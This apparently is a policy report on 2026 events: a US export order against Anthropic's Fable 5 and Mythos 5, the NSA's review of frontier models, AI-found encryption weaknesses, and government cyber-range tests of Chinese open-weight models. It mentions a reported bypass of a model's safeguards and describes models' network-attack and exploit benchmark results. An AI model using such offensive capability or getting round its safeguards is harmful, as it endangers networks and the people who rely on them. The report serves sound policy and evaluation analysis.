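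Anthropic trained a new filter anyway. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to grade a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass added almost nothing to existing tools. The government presumably feared that the same method would work for much more than Amazon had tried.

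### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal provisions.

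One was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the President to run an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce then controls those technologies and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The law therefore explicitly allows a letter, but only for technology that the government has already identified.

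Nothing public shows that the government did this for Fable 5. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about it on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true, but it does not explain how Commerce identified the technology.

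Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. Because Lutnick's order covered the whole world, a rule written for military intelligence in those countries would on paper have applied to a Canadian power company.

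The section is an imperfect fit even for China, because it covers the intelligence services of the armed forces and leaves other spy agencies to a different section. Anthropic had linked the targets of GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, to the interests of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

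### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. A user in Toronto sent a question and received an answer, but the model's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, but the technology itself does not.

BIS had told companies for years that this kind of access was not an export. In 2009 it reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by the software industry group BSA (2023). In 2014 it applied the same reasoning to people who use a program online without downloading it, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

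A separate rule on "deemed exports" covers foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to one of them, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. In 2011 BIS said that a cloud provider whose foreign staff could see customers' controlled data was not making a deemed export, because the provider was not an exporter. Export Law Blog criticised that logic at the time, but companies relied on it.

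Commerce could argue that an AI model differs from ordinary online software because a rival can collect enough of its answers to train a partial copy, a method known as distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, finds this argument unconvincing. BIS has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

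*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a better argument for the government, calling its legal authority plausible. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building a restricted hacking tool. That would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with contracts and homework. To defend a blanket ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

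The weights are the easiest thing to classify as technology, but a control on them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including people it might have needed to fix the safeguards.

Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power, since the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to grant it.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in Washington, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

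Legion also argued that the order interfered with "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from government controls. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack this protection. But section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars Commerce from using it to control technology covered by the sanctions law's exceptions. A court would still have had to decide whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

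It never got the chance, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Kessler seemed to agree, though he saw this as an advantage. He told Congress that developers had now learned BIS could restrict their models.

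### The case for the order

The best case for the order rests on how little officials knew on 12 June. A company with a large stake in Anthropic's success had warned them about a model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Chinese state hackers had used Claude accounts before, and officials worried about Chinese access to the new models and about China copying them through distillation. They asked Anthropic to pause and it refused, so they turned to export controls, which a senior official called "a last resort" in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

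An unnecessary order would take a product away from customers for a few weeks, but failing to act on a real threat might let a foreign intelligence service gain access to networks that it could keep for years. The order was also easy to reverse, and the government later reversed it.

This is a reasonable argument for taking Fable 5 offline for a few days, but a weaker one for Mythos 5, whose main protection was its short list of vetted users. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, but Anthropic's account concerns only Fable 5. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, but the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws.

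The order also left comparable models from other companies on sale, so some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The suspicion became a little less convincing on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). However, OpenAI did so in response to a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

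### Reactions from allies and security experts

President Macron of France publicly warned European governments not to rely on models that could disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain was in an especially awkward position because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else.

The German Marshall Fund reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. A security researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings called the order an "own goal" for national defence, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

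The Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, argued that ad hoc controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on its work when they warn that unexplained letters create uncertainty and push users towards rival suppliers. Customers who cannot predict which models Washington will withdraw have a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, and many of the best of these are Chinese. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* make much the same argument.

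It is plausible, but its effect is hard to measure. Chinese models were already attractive because they were cheap, and a company that replaced Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 was still using an American model. The order probably mattered more to governments and infrastructure operators, which choose systems they expect to keep for many years.

### Are frontier models a chokepoint?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have a theory about this kind of power, and Woodward and Rogoyski apply it to AI. Some global networks, such as the one that carries messages between banks, run through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

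The June order shows that Washington can cut off a model within hours, but it was a clumsy way to put pressure on other countries. It hit American customers as hard as Chinese ones, and Washington does not seem to have asked any foreign government for anything in return for access. The order put pressure on Anthropic instead. A state that wants to reward friends and punish enemies needs selective access, which began only with the list of approved users on 26 June.

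A chokepoint also works only if users can't easily switch to a comparable model. In June they could use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests suggest that either would have been just as good for the tasks that alarmed the government. The order would have been much more effective if it had covered every American developer, or if Fable 5 had been far ahead of all their models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that people will find a way around any single point of control, and recommended several layers of control, including formal limits on access to running models.

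The panopticon effect gets less attention but may be worth more to Washington. When foreign hackers use American models, American companies can see them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and on 30 June it promised to give the government its threat reports before publishing them. Cutting off access weakens the United States' ability to watch foreign users if it drives them to models on their own machines.

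Farrell and Newman's theory also predicts that people who have been cut off, or fear they will be, look for alternatives. Two older cases show how this can happen.

American law in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could not freely sell it abroad. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the code, and industry lobbied against the rules, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000. A US attempt to stop the spread of open-weight models would probably fail in the same way, because people can copy them as easily as encryption software. The precedent applies poorly to closed models like Fable 5, whose users never receive anything they could copy directly. Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls can do harm for months or years before they fail.

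Satellite navigation is closer to the June order, because GPS is also a service that the United States runs and can deny, and the risk of denial led Europe to build Galileo. But navigation satellites work for years, and Galileo did not have to improve as fast as frontier models do. The cost of training a leading model has grown by two to three and a half times a year, so a European rival to Fable 5 would soon be out of date unless Europe kept paying for successors. The GPS case is therefore a better guide to why dependent states want their own models than to whether they can have them.

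### What dependent states can do

Since almost no dependent state can keep up with frontier training, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper measures, starting with negotiated guarantees of access. The guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops. Dependent states have things to bargain with, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. But guarantees require concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a huge AI campus.

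It is also unclear how much a guarantee would have helped on 12 June. Commerce went from a phone call to a worldwide order in one afternoon, and officials who believe they face an emergency may not stop to consult. A promise of quick exemptions for named allied agencies seems more realistic, since Lutnick granted American organisations something similar within two weeks.

Domestic inference means running models on computers under national control. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a modest system for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a system protects a country if a provider withdraws its service, but the chips usually come from American companies. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of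 those partners are American.

Those computers could run open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally instead of relying on a website or hosting company, which a government could also cut off. Local storage became more pressing in July 2026, when reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted protests from American startups and large technology companies. Without local copies, a country's access to both its American service and its Chinese backup could depend on decisions in Washington.

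An open-weight model will usually be worse than the best closed one, but it can still sort security alerts, review code and decide which flaws to patch first. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback "a floor, not parity". They also want organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to practise switching to the open-weight model. A second supplier would have been the cheapest protection against an interruption like June's, and a local open-weight model would protect against a wider ban.

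Pooling money makes larger systems affordable. The EU planned four or five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. Pooling could give smaller European countries good domestic inference capacity, but at this scale Europe would still trail the leading American developers.

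Britain shows the limits of these measures. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model, and the country has one of the world's best AI testing institutes. None of this kept Fable 5 running in June, so Woodward and Rogoyski see Britain's remaining weakness as mainly diplomatic. They suggest that poorer countries start with ordinary security, because a pound spent on patching and passwords almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

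### A transatlantic forum and a G7 coalition

The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank on transatlantic relations, proposes a working group where the United States and Europe could settle disputes over access to models before access is cut off. It would build on a promise in the US–EU trade framework to seek mutual recognition of cybersecurity rules. Existing international export-control groups usually need consensus among many members, which the Fund considers far too slow for AI.

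At the G7 summit in France, held while the order was in force, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules over lunch with the leaders. Members would get structured access to advanced models, keep chips from adversaries and cooperate on cyber threats. All three companies would benefit from predictable access to allied markets, though that alone is not a reason to reject the proposal. The coalition would remove the problem Macron described only if its rules also bound the US government.

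When the Fund published its proposal, neither the working group nor the coalition existed. The European Commission had taken a smaller step in July with an action plan to improve its testing of models and set up structured ways to get secure access to them. In the United States, a presidential order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, and Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. None of these measures gives a foreign government a right to keep using an American model.

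American law has not become much clearer either. The Remote Access Security Act is still pending and the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights is gone, so the US government would probably have to send another letter to withdraw another model from foreign users at short notice.

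## The NSA: using frontier models, reviewing them and the encryption findings

The Commerce Department signed the June export order, but the NSA knows more than any other American agency about breaking into networks. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military systems, and frontier models are useful for both jobs. In 2026 it was a customer of the American developers and reviewed their unreleased models. In December it had to warn the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

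### A Pentagon agency and a blacklisted company

In April 2026, Axios reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and was fighting the company in court. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the NSA could look for software flaws without violating either limit.

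The court fight was still going on in June, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the NSA from dealing with Anthropic. In December the agency issued a national warning based partly on information from the company.

What the NSA did with Mythos Preview is not public. A flaw in a common operating system could help the agency protect the Pentagon's computers or break into someone else's, so it has to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the flaw secret. It chose badly with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit it kept for years. The exploit leaked in 2017 and was then used in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

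### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner receives classified briefings, so he may well have been describing a real test, but his description could apply to very different kinds of test.

The government keeps classified networks separate from the internet, so testers presumably put the model inside them, or on copies, and perhaps gave it an ordinary user's account. That would resemble AISI's range The Last Ones, where the model starts with a foothold. "Broken into" could mean anything from exploiting one flaw on one machine to reading the most sensitive files.

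There is reason to doubt the most alarming interpretation. In AISI's tests that spring, the model often failed to complete The Last Ones, even with nobody defending the network. Near-total success against defended government systems, which should be harder targets, would be a far better result. It is still possible, because administrators of isolated networks sometimes rely on the isolation and leave old software in place. In that case, the result would reflect the networks' weakness as much as the model's ability.

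Even the mildest version is bad news for the agencies, since isolation does little to stop an insider who already has a login.

### What is public about American attacks

There is little public evidence that American agencies use AI to attack foreign networks. The United States has the skill and the motive. It helped build Stuxnet, and its hackers have disrupted Chinese campaigns, but neither fact shows what part frontier models now play in its operations.

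The lack of public reports is weak evidence of restraint, because most public cases come from American developers who caught hackers breaking their rules. A developer has little reason to publish what an American agency does when that agency is a customer under contract. If the agency runs the model on its own classified computers, the developer may not know how the model is used.

The NSA probably uses a model this good at exploiting flaws for offence as well as defence, but that is a guess. Nobody outside the government can say which targets the agency has chosen, how much it lets an agent do alone or whether any operation has gone wrong.

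### Reviewing models before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of AI models before their release. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has tested models' hacking abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. CAISI can advise a developer to delay a release, but it cannot block one because the reviews are voluntary.

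In practice, a developer who ignores the government takes a risk, as Anthropic learned from the export order ten days later.

In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he doesn't name them. A rejection could have been anything from a request for a stronger filter to the end of a planned release, so it is hard to know how strict the regime is.

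The intelligence agencies have also gained influence over AI policy more openly. President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton's office oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly contributed to the choice. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to test the best models by attacking them and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. That seems a little unfair to CAISI, which also tests top models, though with far fewer people than the NSA's tens of thousands.

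Some secrecy is reasonable, because if officials announced that they had delayed a model for its ability to break a certain kind of software, they would tell attackers where to look. But a developer can hardly appeal against an unpublished rule, and a foreign government waiting for a model can't tell whether a delay is due to a dangerous ability, a commercial decision or a grudge. The US government both uses and reviews models, so it may also be protecting its own access, as it reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

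### How public-key encryption works

The encryption findings put both of the NSA's jobs under strain at once, because the weaknesses are in methods that nearly everyone uses.

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met safely agree on a password over a line that someone else is tapping. It uses a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. Browsers, messaging apps and banks use such methods to agree on a shared secret, which then encrypts the rest of the conversation. A related method produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update.

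RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy and recovering them from their product is hard. In a toy version, the owner picks 53 and 61 and publishes their product, 3,233, along with the number 17. To send the message 65, someone raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and sends the remainder, 2,790. The owner can use the two primes to calculate a private number, 2,753. Raising 2,790 to that power and again taking the remainder gives 65.

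An eavesdropper could factor 3,233 in seconds and then calculate the private number. Real RSA keys are usually at least 2,048 bits long, or more than 600 decimal digits. No publicly known method can factor a properly made key of that size on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, uses points on a curve. The owner adds an agreed point to itself a secret number of times, using a special rule for addition. The resulting point is public, but working out the number of additions from it is extremely hard.

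No one has proved that either problem must be hard. People trust these systems because mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to break them. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. A sufficiently large quantum computer would also break both systems. According to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026), NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, in 2024, and governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to them.

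### What AI found and did not find

News of three separate pieces of work came out within about a month, and people often confused them.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Security standards had long advised against keys that short, so the results mattered mainly for neglected systems. But they showed that AI could find something new in one of the most heavily studied areas of cryptography.

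On 30 November Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The NSA has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM, an affected standard that is central to the planned switch to quantum-resistant encryption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

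The most important findings are still secret. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there, and fixing a piece of software won't remove them. The companies said the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

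They did not say which systems were weak. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's public advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger curve might work as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no big advance in quantum hardware.

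Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been privately briefed, gave broader advice: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince may have known more than Valsorda, or he may just have wanted people to stop hoping their own systems were safe. The day before the NSA's warning, he told Fortune that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics behind internet security (Nolan, 2026, *This isn't over*).

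How dangerous a weakness in encryption is depends on how much it reduces the work of an attack. The best publicly known attack on a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. An attacker who could perform 10^16 steps a second would need about a million billion years to finish it. If a new method cut the work to 2^100 steps, cryptographers would be alarmed, but the attack would still take four million years. At 2^70 steps, it would take a day and a half.

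VandeHei reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. That could mean they have a method that needs more compute than they can use, or that they expect more AI research to produce one. The second reading seems more consistent with the joint statement, though the first would also fit if the method needed far more compute than anyone could obtain.

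Online rumours went much further, speculating that models were close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most specialists expect the answer to be no, and proving that would not break any encryption. A proof that the answer is yes would be disastrous for public-key encryption only if it came with a practical method for solving such problems.

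### The NSA's warning

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then backed the call to upgrade.

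The two government messages are consistent, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start before the danger is immediate. But without details they were hard to interpret, and investors sold Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures. By Saturday, an American official had told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

The deadline behind the advice is 1 January 2027, when the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules begin requiring most newly bought equipment for national security systems to support its approved post-quantum methods. The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This problem is familiar in power and water utilities, where a controller may stay in service for decades. If the manufacturer built the method for checking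 updates permanently into the controller's hardware, an attacker who learned to forge signatures could send it a false update, and the utility would have to replace the device.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one encryption method for another without rebuilding the whole system. Anthropic's work on ML-KEM makes this seem wise. The attack is only theoretical, but if everyone moves to a few new standards and AI later finds a better attack on one of them, its users will have to switch again.

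Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Most organisations will be slower because they first have to find every place they use the old methods, including in products whose manufacturers have gone out of business.

### Traffic that spies have already stored

Upgrading encryption protects only what people send afterwards. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Telecoms networks are an obvious place to collect it, and Salt Typhoon spent a long time inside American ones.

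Suppose a spy service copied an encrypted diplomatic message in December 2026 that has to stay secret for ten years. If the service learns to break the encryption in 2031, the secret gets out five years early. Upgrading the encryption the day after sending the message would not prevent this, because the foreign ministry cannot recall the copy.

The danger depends on how long the information stays sensitive. A stolen card number is worthless once the bank has replaced the card, but an informant's name or the layout of a substation can stay sensitive for decades. An intelligence service must also have stored the right traffic. Storing all of it is expensive, so the service probably saves the communications of governments, defence companies and a few other valuable targets.

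Digital signatures differ from encryption because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2031 can't send a false software update in 2026. Organisations with long-lived secrets therefore have the most reason to hurry with encryption. Those with long-lived equipment also need to worry about how that equipment checks signatures.

### The reported request to pause

The conversations behind the warning began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The administration then asked them to pause.

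On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays this account and adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours circulated online. A Reuters story, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), includes Google among the companies that paused. One of its two anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November.

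In their joint statement the two companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and saying that it was not slowing AI. This denial may contradict the reports less than it seems to, since halting one line of research would barely slow AI as a whole. Three news organisations reported a request, so there probably was one, but its exact terms and how fully each company complied are uncertain.

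The NSA is also considering lasting rules, according to Geo News. The rules could require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The agency has shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them.

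A first look would help the NSA warn the owners of vulnerable systems. It would also give the country's code-breakers a period in which only they knew of a weakness. The NSA issued a warning here sooner than even the companies expected. That counts in its favour, although it could hardly have relied on keeping the flaws secret when at least two companies knew about them.

### Would a pause keep the findings from China?

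Some American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The worry is serious because the labs are largely responsible for their own security, and a mathematical method, which may fit in a few pages, is much easier to steal than a data centre. If the labs stopped looking for such methods, they would at least not create new ones that could be stolen.

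Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts much of this. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. If American researchers stop, they may leave a weakness for someone else to find first. Goldwasser co-founded an encryption company, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

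The labs' account supports her. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer with a good enough model could do the same. Chinese developers have less compute, which might delay them, but they now know there is something to find. The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, presumably to limit what else they reveal.

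A pause also gives competitors time to catch up. One source told Reuters that the work at Anthropic had been on hold for nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. This calculation is crude because a lead in general ability may not carry over to one branch of mathematics, and the American models kept improving in the meantime.

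Goldwasser's distinction between research and disclosure seems right. A lab can keep looking for weaknesses while telling only the people who need to fix them, and the small team that the NSA reportedly asked for might do this. Its success would depend largely on who may join, because people working in Europe did much of the design of ML-KEM and American AI companies employ foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it.

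Other governments have a similar problem. British officials confirmed an undisclosed issue with current cryptography, so Britain evidently knows something about it. Governments without such close ties to the NSA have to rely largely on its word when deciding how much to spend on replacing their encryption, and how fast, even though the agency's job also includes reading their messages.

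## Kimi K3: open weights, distillation and the gap between American and Chinese models

A pause or an export order gains only as much time as a Chinese developer needs to do the same work. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, which gave British and American testers a good chance to measure that time. Moonshot promised to publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI tested K3 together and reported on 23 July. Moonshot then released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

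### What the testers found

In the joint assessment published by NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

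ExploitBench tracks how far a model gets with each flaw. An early step is to crash the browser, which shows that the flaw is real but is of little use to an attacker. A later step is to read and change the browser's memory, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 reached the last step on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

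K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so K3 was about five months behind on this test. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a foothold.

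The testers turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A hacker with an ordinary account would therefore notice a smaller difference between the models than the scores suggest.

CAISI also combines many tests into one score for overall hacking ability, but K3's score comes only from ExploitBench. That test covers 41 flaws in one piece of software, which is a narrow basis for an overall ranking. Exploit development may also be K3's weakest skill, in which case the score understates its overall ability.

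### How many months behind?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to one released four months earlier.

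AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven months on its cyber ranges. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The Center for a New American Security puts Chinese AI in general three to twelve months behind, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

Some security researchers thought GLM-5.2 had already caught up with Mythos in certain kinds of bug-finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by ChinaTechNews in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). That is compatible with the test results, since Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

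The newest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, publishing the weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new ranges. The easiest, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network without any passwords, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though it came close.

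These differences are too small to show that the Chinese model is better. They do suggest that within about five months anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had limited to a short list of vetted users. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that AISI did not test exploit development, at which K3 had done so badly.

Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can beat Zero Energy should appear in the first half of 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

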